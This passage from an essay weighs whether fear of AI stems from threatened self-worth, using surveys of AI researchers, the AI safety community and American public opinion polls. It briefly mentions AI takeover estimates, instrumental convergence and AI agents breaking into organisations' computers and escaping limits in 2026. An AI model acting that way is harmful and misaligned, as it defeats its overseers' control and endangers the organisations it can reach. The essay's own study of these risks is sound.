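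That deals with one kind of bias, but it doesn't show that the 85% who didn't reply would agree. A researcher who considers all talk of superintelligence ridiculous might have closed the survey after the first page. Grace accepts that some people refuse because of their opinions, and says that about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. But even if everyone who didn't reply put the risk at zero, 6% to 8% of all the researchers contacted would have put it at 10% or more. That is far from half, but it would still be an unusual share of experts in most industries.

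The response rate fell to 10% in the 2024 round. AI Impacts also thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the outlets where the group found people to survey.

The UCL survey has the same problem, but worse. Grace puts its response rate at 4%, and says that its team chose whom to contact in a way that outsiders can't check and apparently dropped a fifth of the completed surveys. She runs the rival survey, so she is hardly neutral, but a 4% response rate is low. Critics who reject the 5% figure because too few people replied have the same reason to reject the 3% figure.

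The answers may also have depended on how the questions were worded. Researchers saw randomly assigned versions of the extinction question. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, and another only about cases where humans fail to control advanced AI. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet in 2023 the median for one version was 10% instead of 5%, and it appears to have been the version about control. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong seems to have made disaster easier to imagine.

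The answers about timing were stranger. In 2023 the researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* by 2047, but every *job* only by 2116. A job is made of tasks, so a gap of almost seventy years makes little sense. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why it exists, and warn that being an expert in AI research doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting.

Estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace mentions an experiment in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage. Grace doubts that researchers who write 5% just mean "unlikely". Someone who meant a millionth of a percent would more naturally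 write 0% or 1%, and researchers who have thought hard about the subject, and so should have noticed the mistake, give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers.

Some respondents may also have repeated a figure they had heard. When Kauk asked 241 language models the question, their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than humans' did. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating figures from their training data, which includes published polls of experts. But researchers' median answer was already 5% in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, when there were no headlines about such polls to repeat.

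The 5% and the 10% are researchers' opinions, not measurements of the danger, and Grace doesn't treat them as measurements. She argues that the answers matter because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The surveys refute that claim, but they show much less clearly how large most researchers think the risk is, because the answers change with the wording of the question and researchers disagree widely.

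### Knowing the arguments

Even if thinking about the subject makes little difference to the median, knowing the arguments may still matter. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts which AI safety concepts they had heard of and how far they agreed with common objections to AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a machine will find power and survival useful whatever its goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

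Field's result suggests that people worry about AI because they have heard arguments for worrying, or at least that hearing the arguments and worrying go together. This counts against the view that the fear comes first and people find reasons for it later. If the fear came from pride in one's intelligence, a proud researcher should have it whether or not she had read about instrumental goals.

Concern could easily come first, since someone who is already frightened has more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. The result may also depend heavily on the AI safety researchers in the survey. They agreed strongly that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, averaging 4.71 on a five-point scale, while the averages for academics and engineers were below 4. Safety researchers also know the terms because of their job, so including them would produce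 a link between knowledge and concern even if there were none among everyone else. The survey had only 111 participants, which leaves few for a separate comparison without the safety researchers, and people who volunteer for a survey on this subject may not resemble other experts.

Field's respondents were less divided than the term "p(doom)" suggests. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, just as an engineer can think newspapers give bridge collapses too much attention and still want bridge builders to think about them.

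In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked some researchers to explain other people's concern about AI. Of the 671 who got this question, 54.7% attributed the concern largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of people who expect an evil robot, or who believe that a chatbot is in love with them. Even so, the result is striking because about half of the survey's respondents gave extinction or something like it at least a 5% chance.

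The researchers had no chance to say that people fear AI because it threatens their self-worth, so the result is no evidence for or against that explanation. It does show that experts readily attribute other people's fear to ignorance, a failing the experts don't share.

### Researchers and the public

Testing the fourth prediction requires comparing AI researchers with people outside the profession. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked AI experts and American adults the same questions. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. About half of the public was more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts.

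That is the opposite of what the fourth prediction says about educated and intellectual groups. Low expectations of AI don't explain why the experts were less worried. In forecasts by a separate panel of experts and members of the public, which Portfolio also describes, the public expected less progress than the experts did 71% of the time. So the people who expect machines to become cleverer sooner are, on the whole, less worried. If people's main fear were being outdone by a machine, one would expect the experts to be more frightened, unless something else about them was reducing their fear.

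O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL found a smaller gap between AI researchers and the public. They compared their researchers' answers with existing surveys of the public and were surprised by how similarly the two groups judged and ranked risks. The groups differed mainly over the benefits. This is compatible with Pew's results, because people who agree about the risks can still differ in their overall view of AI. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also to flood the internet with lies can be more excited than concerned, while someone who expects only the lies will be more concerned than excited.

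It also suggests that researchers don't have a special fear of their own. O'Donovan and his co-authors found that they have the same worries as ordinary people who read the news. If an unusual attachment to intelligence explained researchers' worries, those worries should be unusual too.

AI researchers seem less inclined than the public to reserve feeling for humans. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 Americans when AI systems might have subjective experience, meaning that there would be something it feels like to be one. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that this would never happen, and the median member of the public gave 25%. Feeling is one of the qualities people use to set humans apart when machines take over logic, as the experiments on what makes humans special found. Researchers may simply have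 a more mechanical view of the mind, but they don't seem to be defending human distinctiveness.

### A profession that profits from clever machines

Pride may still affect how much AI researchers worry about AI. Their work depends on their intelligence, but a clever machine doesn't threaten them as it does other clever people. Unlike people in other intellectual professions, they have for most of their field's history counted it as a success when a machine outperformed humans. Lee Sedol was devastated when he lost to AlphaGo, while AlphaGo's programmers became famous. A mathematician may feel diminished when a model proves a theorem, but the person who trained the model may feel proud.

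So comparing experts with the public is a bad test of the fourth prediction, whether the result seems to support the prediction or contradict it. The experts' calm doesn't show that people who prize intelligence are unworried, because the experts get credit for the AI advances that are supposed to hurt them. Surveys of mathematicians, novelists or translators would be more informative if they also measured what each person knew about AI.

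AI researchers' situation is changing because AI systems have begun to do AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and the main AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This would also automate their own jobs, so self-interest may contribute to their concern.

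The researchers worried that if AI systems improve AI systems, progress could become too fast for anyone to check what the systems are doing. People in any job could reasonably share that worry. The self-worth explanation also doesn't obviously predict why university researchers were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth, since both groups presumably value their own intelligence. The academics may have been in denial, or the company staff may have seen better systems.

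The AI Impacts surveys offer a little evidence against denial. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecasts for automating surgeons, shop assistants and lorry drivers all moved later, while their forecast for automating AI researchers moved earlier. People protecting their sense of worth would probably do the reverse and conclude that their own work was harder to automate than everyone else's. The question that respondents skipped most often in the 2023 survey was how many years it would take before their own occupation could be automated, but 90% answered it, so the skipped answers are weak evidence of wounded pride.

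Researchers may also worry less because they have a stake in the field. A researcher who concludes that her field may kill everyone has to consider giving up her salary, her friends' good opinion and perhaps twenty years of work, so it is more comfortable to decide that the risk is exaggerated. People who are horrified by AI when they are young will also probably study something else. Both effects would make researchers look less worried than equally informed people outside the field.

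Company researchers have the most money at stake, but the surveys don't show them worrying least. In the UCL survey, about 3% of researchers in both universities and industry named existential risk, and in the interviews, company researchers took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. This counts against money being the main thing keeping worry down, but academics have stakes too. They need grants, their students want jobs at the companies, and few people enjoy telling a conference that its subject is dangerous.

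Having a stake in AI can also make researchers more worried about it. A warning that AI could end the world implies that the people building it are doing the most important work in history, and a researcher can now make a career out of preventing the disaster. So knowledge, self-interest or the kind of person who enters the field could explain either a low or a high level of worry among researchers. Surveying the same people before they enter AI research and after they leave it would help separate these explanations, especially if some left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as illness or retirement.

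## AI safety researchers and laboratory employees

Critics who attribute fear of AI to pride in intelligence usually mean the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and writers who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. If anyone fears AI because their self-worth depends on being intelligent, people in this group should. They think disaster is more likely than other AI researchers do, they often argue about intelligence, and many of them get no credit when AI improves.

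### What 59 leaders expect

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked those due to attend for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 published answers had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The median in AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers was 10%.

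The comparison is rough because the summit question didn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and some respondents consider disempowerment much more likely. One put extinction alone below 10%. A researcher who commented on the results gave about a 35% chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years. He or she mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, those figures imply a roughly 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that decade.

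Some respondents defined disempowerment in ways that are hard to reconcile with distinctiveness threat, since they excluded outcomes that people who could not bear to be surpassed by machines would probably include. One would not call a future without present-day humans disempowerment as long as human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another made an exception for deliberately handing the future to a successor species that kept many human values, even if its members were AIs.

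Several selection effects shaped the sample. The organisers chose whom to invite, some invitees presumably didn't attend or didn't answer, and the 59 are those who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Someone who thinks AI is harmless is unlikely to become a leader in preventing AI catastrophe. People who mainly worry about present harms, such as biased hiring software, often call themselves AI ethicists and would probably not go to a summit on existential risk.

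These filters remove pessimists as well as sceptics. One critic guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another listed five groups with distinct outlooks, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone unless research stops. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. Including more campaigners and more of Yudkowsky's allies would probably have raised the median, while including more sceptics might have lowered it, so 25% could be too low or too high for the community as a whole.

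The leaders' priorities don't suggest an obsession with superior machines. When the organisers asked where extra resources should go, 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on preventing humans from using AI to seize power. On balance, they wanted slightly less spent on preventing AI systems from taking over by themselves. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three fields most in need of significantly more resources. It ranked tenth out of fourteen, well behind advocacy and policy. These answers don't fit the critics' claim that worriers overrate intelligence, because the leaders seem to think politics will matter more than clever research.

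But the question was about additional resources, and some respondents may have thought that rogue AI and technical research already got enough. Before answering, some people had also read popular memos for the meeting that argued for more attention to human takeovers.

### Who belongs to the community

The AI safety community overlaps heavily with the LessWrong forum and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Both survey their members. In the 2020 survey of effective altruists, about 70% of respondents were men, about three-quarters were white, and the median age was 27. Most had a degree or were studying for one.

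Respondents to LessWrong's surveys in the early 2010s were an even narrower group. More than four-fifths were men, and computing was the most common occupation. The organisers also asked for people's IQ, and those who answered reported an average of about 138, which is in the top 1% of the population. The true average was probably lower, because many respondents left the question blank and people remember flattering scores better than disappointing ones. Still, few communities ask their members for their IQ, so the question suggests that the LessWrong community cared about it.

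People who cared about intelligence did not automatically see AI as the greatest threat. In the 2013 survey, more respondents named an engineered pandemic than a hostile AI as the most likely cause of a disaster that would kill over 90% of humanity this century. AI was much weaker then, but the forum already specialised in the argument about superintelligence.

None of these surveys measured how much respondents' self-worth depended on being clever, so it is unknown whether the members who prize intelligence most also give the highest estimates of risk. IQ is no substitute, because people with the same score can differ in how much they care about being clever. The surveys also may not describe today's professionals well. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017,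 and over a thousand did by 2025. Most of the current workforce therefore arrived after the surveys that asked about IQ.

### Forums, prizes and funding

Sociologists have paid more attention to how the AI safety community recruits and persuades than to its members' self-esteem. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, Ahmed (2023) describes a study that she and colleagues at Princeton University began in spring 2022. They read the foundational texts on existential risk, tracked which research, fellowships and institutions received funding, and examined what that funding produced.

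Ahmed and colleagues found a closely connected set of communities with four main activities. Members meet on web forums and get career advice from organisations such as 80,000 Hours. They forecast when AI will reach particular abilities, and they do research, for example on how to make AI systems follow human values. They also run prize competitions, some worth up to $1 million and some attached to academic computer science conferences. Ahmed says that a growing number of newcomers have no ties to effective altruism but must still pass through institutions that its ideas have shaped.

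The resulting paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, opens with an imaginary student interested in the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds a forum, takes a job at an AI company and spends her evenings reading safety research posted by other forum members. Almost everyone she learns from already believes in the danger. The sketch shows how a belief could spread and survive without much outside criticism, but the study didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after joining. The student only has to want to do good and enjoy being around the other members for this explanation to work, whether or not she is proud of her intelligence.

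The closest thing to the self-worth version comes from Bill Benzon, a reader of Ahmed's essay who had posted on LessWrong for over a year while disagreeing with the site's outlook. He likens the movement to the 1960s counterculture. In the subtitle of his own article about it, "From the Reification of IQ to the AI Apocalypse", he presents the belief in doom as an outgrowth of an exaggerated respect for IQ. That is nearer to the overrating version, and he offers it as a participant's impression.

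Members of this group said little in direct reply to the study. When someone posted its abstract on LessWrong, the few people who answered mostly said that it was hard to read. The charge that the field is insular has been better received. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* acknowledges that researchers who developed their ideas outside universities avoided academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* complains that the field strongly prefers to hire people already in it, and calls this tribalism.

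AI safety research used to rely on one main donor. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's money and publications, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. This makes it harder to argue that researchers express alarm to please a single rich patron. But officials probably began funding the field because they had come to share some of the worry, so a researcher who stopped worrying might still find it harder to get a grant.

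### Eugenics and the wish to be surpassed

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists give great weight to effects on the far future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's institute, DAIR, they argue that these movements supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and that this motive goes back to the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America.

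Intelligence is central to this history. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that eugenicists wanted to breed for traits such as intelligence, and that some went on to imagine a species superior to humans. Torres also describes rationalism, the movement that grew around LessWrong, as an attempt to "optimize our smartness".

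Gebru and Torres draw on books, manifestos, funding links and shared affiliations, and on Torres's own years as a longtermist. This is reasonable evidence that several people who shaped the field prize intelligence. It doesn't explain why some of them fear AI, because Gebru and Torres trace AI's greatest enthusiasts to the same intellectual origins. Torres says that the optimists and the "doomers" share a vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. If both camps prize intelligence, something else must explain the difference. Distinctiveness threat is also unlikely to explain fear among people who hope to create a superior species.

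Gebru wonders whether scientists who become alarmed about extinction want "to feel super important", and she cites the researcher Kyunghyun Cho, who says that many people in Silicon Valley feel that only they can save the world. This motive involves pride that hasn't been hurt, so a critic who also attributes the same person's fear to threatened self-worth has to say which feeling is stronger.

Torres's change of mind doesn't fit the self-worth version either. In 2017 Torres was defending warnings about superintelligence against sceptics, but by 2023 they considered the movement dangerous. They give three reasons for leaving, none of which has much to do with feeling less threatened by intelligent machines: they began to read scholars who weren't white men, they found the philosophical case for longtermism weaker than they had hoped, and they learned how earlier utopian movements had turned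 violent.

Members have answered that the bundle lumps together people who disagree. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist", referring to another of the seven movements. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan notes that an effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan accepts that the concept helps outsiders see assumptions that rivals in Silicon Valley share, including that human minds aren't special or unique. But Brennan thinks the real dispute with Torres is factual, because anyone who believes AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

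### Apocalyptic themes

Other scholars compare the community's beliefs with religion, as Cegłowski did. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares warnings about AI with Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world and finds the same sequence in both: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity may perish, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI story, the rescuer is the technologist who works out how to make a superintelligence share human values.

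That role flatters clever people. But Thelot compares texts, so the essay can't show what any believer feels. The sequence is also loose enough to fit real dangers, and one of Thelot's own examples of rescue is scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Thelot also concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings less relevant to policy. That doesn't follow, because a story about an asteroid would follow the same sequence whether or not one was coming.

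For a 2019 article, the anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists and groups preoccupied with superintelligence. She found religious forms and strong emotions, including both hope and despair about a future beyond humanity. Her research wasn't designed to measure how common these were, or to establish whether people's despair came before or after their forecasts.

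Brennan responds cheerfully to the comparison with religion, saying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the 1930s. If a community that works together for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is all for religion.

### Why the estimates are so high

These accounts leave four possible explanations for the leaders' high estimates. The leaders may base their identity on intelligence and so fear a machine more intelligent than they are. The field may attract people who were already persuaded. Its members may have spent more time considering the arguments, or they may reinforce one another's beliefs.

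Selection could produce high estimates of AI risk even if working in the field changed nobody's mind. Suppose 100,000 people hear the argument for AI risk and 2% of them then put the risk at 25% or more. If only those people change careers, the field gains 2,000 workers with a median estimate of at least 25%, even though the other 98% of people who heard the argument put the risk lower. 80,000 Hours says much of the field's growth came from active recruitment, and it tells prospective recruiters that dedication to the cause is critical. Selection must therefore explain a good part of the difference between the field's estimates and those of other researchers, but it can't explain why some people find the argument convincing in the first place.

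Exposure to safety concepts may explain the rest. Field's survey found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with them. But more exposure doesn't always lead to agreement. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent several weeks examining one another's arguments. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither side moved much. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with records of unusually accurate prediction. They presumably take some pride in thinking well too, but that pride didn't make them afraid of AI.

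Whether an argument or the person making it changed someone's mind is hard to tell. Gebru recalls that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, was unconcerned about extinction until he talked to the physicist Max Tegmark, and then "all of a sudden" was a doomer. She compares this to religious conversion, but a good argument from Tegmark would have had the same effect. The notes to *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, describe a community that keeps itself going by reproducing its own sense of urgency. That is plausible for people who work, socialise and read online with others who expect disaster, though they would also talk urgently if they were right about the danger.

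Organisers of introductory AI safety courses could test the four explanations against each other if they had more applicants than places. They could randomly assign applicants to a discussion group, to the same reading done alone, or to a waiting list. They would ask everyone to estimate the risk from AI at the start, at the end and a year later. They would also measure each person's knowledge of AI and how much their self-worth depends on their intelligence.

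If participants' estimates were already high at the start, selection would be the main cause. If people who read alone raised their estimates as much as the discussion groups did, the arguments would explain the rise, and if only the groups raised theirs, social influence would. If the identity explanation is right, people whose self-worth depends on intelligence should start higher or rise further than others who know just as much. All four explanations could be partly true. The study would also need a comparison group of ordinary students, since even the people on the waiting list would have been interested enough to apply.

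So far, some direct evidence about how the field works supports the explanations based on selection and social reinforcement, and a correlation supports the one based on exposure. There is no evidence of either kind for identity, although nobody has looked for it properly.

### Distress in the community

Many members find their beliefs hard to live with. The researcher who gave a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years put a sad-face emoji after the number. On April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that humanity was very unlikely to survive and should aim to "die with dignity", and many readers took the post seriously. The distress in such posts is about everyone dying and about failing to prevent it, unlike Lee Sedol's distress at an opponent he could never beat.

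A few members of the AI safety community have suspected that the fear comes before the belief in AI doom. In November 2022, a LessWrong writer known as Valentine argued that some people obsessed with AI doom were trying to escape a fear that was already in their bodies, and that thinking about doom gave the fear an explanation and kept it going. Critics also offer psychological explanations of this kind, but Valentine didn't attribute the original fear to pride in intelligence, and it could be about anything.

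Distress and high risk estimates would go together whichever came first. Following researchers whose estimates change would help show which did. If a researcher lowers her estimate of the risk from 40% to 2% and starts sleeping well, the belief was probably causing the distress. If she stays just as frightened but shifts her fear to pandemics, Valentine's account becomes more plausible. Interviews with people who have left the field would be a start, particularly those who left because they changed their minds rather than because they were exhausted.

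### Employees of the AI companies

Some people who build the most advanced AI systems also worry about them. In 2024, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* cited a report commissioned by the US State Department, which found that many AI employees were concerned about the safety of their work. In July 2026, employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with more than 1,100 signatories at launch.

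That is about as many people as worked full time on AI risk worldwide in 2025, by 80,000 Hours' count. Since much of that field works outside the companies, many of the signatories presumably have other jobs, such as training models or building products. Only people who agree with a letter are expected to sign it, so the signatures can't show what share of employees are worried. Some may have signed because they feared extinction, others because they feared for people's jobs or didn't want to refuse a colleague.

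It is also unclear how far the worry had spread to new people. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with the stated aim of building safe AI, and 80,000 Hours has long directed readers towards safety jobs at such companies. If an employee joined in 2021 because she feared AI and signed a letter about it in 2026, her signature would not show that the worry had spread. Better evidence would be signatures from people who had no connection with the safety community and were unworried when they were hired.

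The self-worth version could explain a change in such people. They were hired for their minds, and AI systems have begun to do some of the work they were proud of, as Bret Taylor said of programming. An engineer who felt diminished by this might well want it to happen more slowly. But she might also have seen systems do things nobody intended. The AI agents that broke into real organisations' computers in 2026 gave employees a reason to worry unrelated to their standing, and staff may have known about such behaviour before the public did.

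The timing of employees' worry would help distinguish the two accounts. Worry should rise after an AI's intellectual triumph if it comes from wounded self-worth, as in the second prediction, and after a model escapes its limits if it comes from danger, even if the escape took little brilliance. The most spectacular intellectual result of the year, OpenAI's announcement about a millennium problem, came in September, so it can't have prompted a letter published in July. The hacking incidents could more plausibly have prompted the signatories who already knew about them. Companies that survey their staff regularly and anonymously could test the two accounts by comparing answers from just before and just after each kind of event.

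## Which Americans worry about AI, and about what

Most Americans don't build AI or read safety forums, so professional pride in the technology and the safety community's recruiting can't explain how they feel about AI. Their views are therefore a useful test of the fourth prediction, about education, and the fifth, about stated worries.

### How many people are worried

In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since.

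The timing of the jump fits the self-worth version, since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and millions of people saw a computer write a passable essay for the first time. The plateau fits less well, because the share of concerned Americans hardly moved between 2023 and 2026, while language models went from making mistakes in school mathematics to proving new theorems. If people are frightened by evidence of a machine's intellect, as the second prediction says, they had far more reason to be frightened in 2026. But many people may not have noticed the progress, or their concern may have grown stronger without changing their answer.

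Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five polls that recruited people at random and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. The size of the positive minority varies widely, however. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and only 9% of people chose the positive one. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). These two answers account for nearly everyone, so people with mixed feelings presumably had to choose one. Few of the 42% can have been enthusiasts, since only 2% of the sample called AI "extremely good".

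In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% a year earlier, Newsmax reported. In September the figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public between the two polls but seem not to have changed this answer, perhaps because such attacks don't affect most people's daily lives.

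Opinion may be changing more on other questions. The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rise in concern, based on a September poll for the Economist. In the same month, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow.

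### Worry about human survival

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of people were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". In the October poll for ABC News, only 33% said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction.

The gap between the two polls probably comes from their wording, not from fear of extinction halving in a couple of weeks. Quinnipiac asked about concern over something that "could potentially" happen, so people could say they were concerned without thinking it likely. The October poll asked how large the risk was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be very concerned and still hesitate to call the risk high.

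Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. They probably do, but some may think the chance is one in ten and others one in ten thousand. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll as showing that most Americans accept AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity. That result is a judgement about risk and doesn't show that most Americans are terrified, as the headline says.

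The policies people support also suggest that most of the 73% don't expect AI to kill them. Only 30% of people in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from the same month, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. A pause that ends with a safety check is easier to support than a permanent ban, but people convinced that AI would kill everyone would presumably want the ban.

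### Young and old

The share of people who are more concerned than excited has changed very differently in different age groups. These are some of the figures that McClain and Park give:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

In 2021 older people were more concerned than younger ones. Since then concern among adults under 30 has nearly doubled, and in some polls they are now more negative than older people. In the October poll for ABC News, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older.

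Polls disagree on whether younger adults are more likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs. In Pew's June survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, about the same share as among people aged 30 to 64. Generation Z was the most pessimistic group in Quinnipiac's March poll, with 81% expecting fewer jobs. But CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a May poll of 2,064 adults, found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Chance may explain part of the disagreement, since only about 400 people in the CBS sample were under 30, which gives a margin of error of at least four points either way for that group. The CBS sample also came from a YouGov panel that people sign up for themselves, a method that Roser avoided because it can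 produce badly biased results.

Most people aged 65 and over have retired, and they were the least likely age group to expect job losses (63%), yet 59% were more concerned than excited. Most of the concerned must therefore be worried about something other than their own livelihood. They may feel that machines are eroding what makes humans special, but they could equally be worried about fraud or their grandchildren.

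Among young adults, worry about jobs is harder to separate from wounded self-worth. They are starting careers, so they would suffer most if entry-level jobs disappeared. They are also still finding out what they are good at, and a machine that does it better could hurt their self-worth. In the two years to June 2026, the share of young adults expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points, and the share more concerned than excited about AI rose by 16. Job worry is therefore a plausible cause of the rise in concern, though not the only one.

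### How the parties changed places

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives results by party for every year since 2021. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2026, the figures were 49% and 56%. In every survey, the party that had lost the last presidential election was more concerned, though the gap in 2025 was only one point. In 2024, Republicans were also 12 points more likely than Democrats to expect fewer jobs, but by 2026 they were 7 points less likely.

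Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI changed most at the political extremes, rising from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and falling by 14 points among conservative Republicans.

How much people value their intelligence presumably didn't change much in three years, so it can't easily explain why liberals became more concerned about AI and conservatives less. Improvements in AI might have made it a bigger threat to liberals' self-worth, but that wouldn't explain why conservatives became less concerned. Politics could explain both changes. President Trump opposes slowing AI development and has called warnings about it a hoax, which gives people who trust him a reason to worry less and people who distrust him a reason to worry more.

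Two polls from September 2026 seem to disagree about how much views on AI differ by party. In a YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious. But CBS News says of its poll that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". YouGov carried out both polls within a week, so neither the pollster nor events between the polls can explain much of the difference.

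The questions can. Suppose that 85% of each party think AI's risks are at least somewhat serious, but more of the Democrats choose "very". A pollster who reports the share calling the risks serious will find no difference between the parties, while one who reports the share calling them very serious may find a difference of 24 points. CBS was summarising answers to many questions, including whether the United States needs AI to compete. The size of the gap elsewhere also depends on the question:

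| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | ABC News |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | ABC News |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 | ABC News |
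| More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 | Pew Research Center |

The parties differ most over inequality, which divided them long before AI. They hardly differ over whether the government should keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults call that extremely or very important, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. So worry is common in both parties, as CBS reports, though YouGov finds that Democrats more often call the risks very serious.

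### Education and income

Education matters most for the fourth prediction, but the evidence differs for general concern, worry about jobs and fear of extinction.

There is little evidence on whether general concern about AI varies with education, because the pollsters' summaries mostly compare ages and parties. The nearest result is from CBS's May poll, in which majorities at every level of education doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. Distrust of the government is different from concern about AI itself, though the people who had these doubts were also especially likely to expect job losses. Graduates could also be far more doubtful than everyone else, even with majorities at every level.

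There is more evidence on worry about jobs, but it conflicts. da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which college graduates were the most worried about losing jobs to AI. In AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll*, by contrast, about 41% of people with household incomes below $50,000 were concerned about AI replacing them at work, and a commentator named Noble says concern is higher among people with less education.

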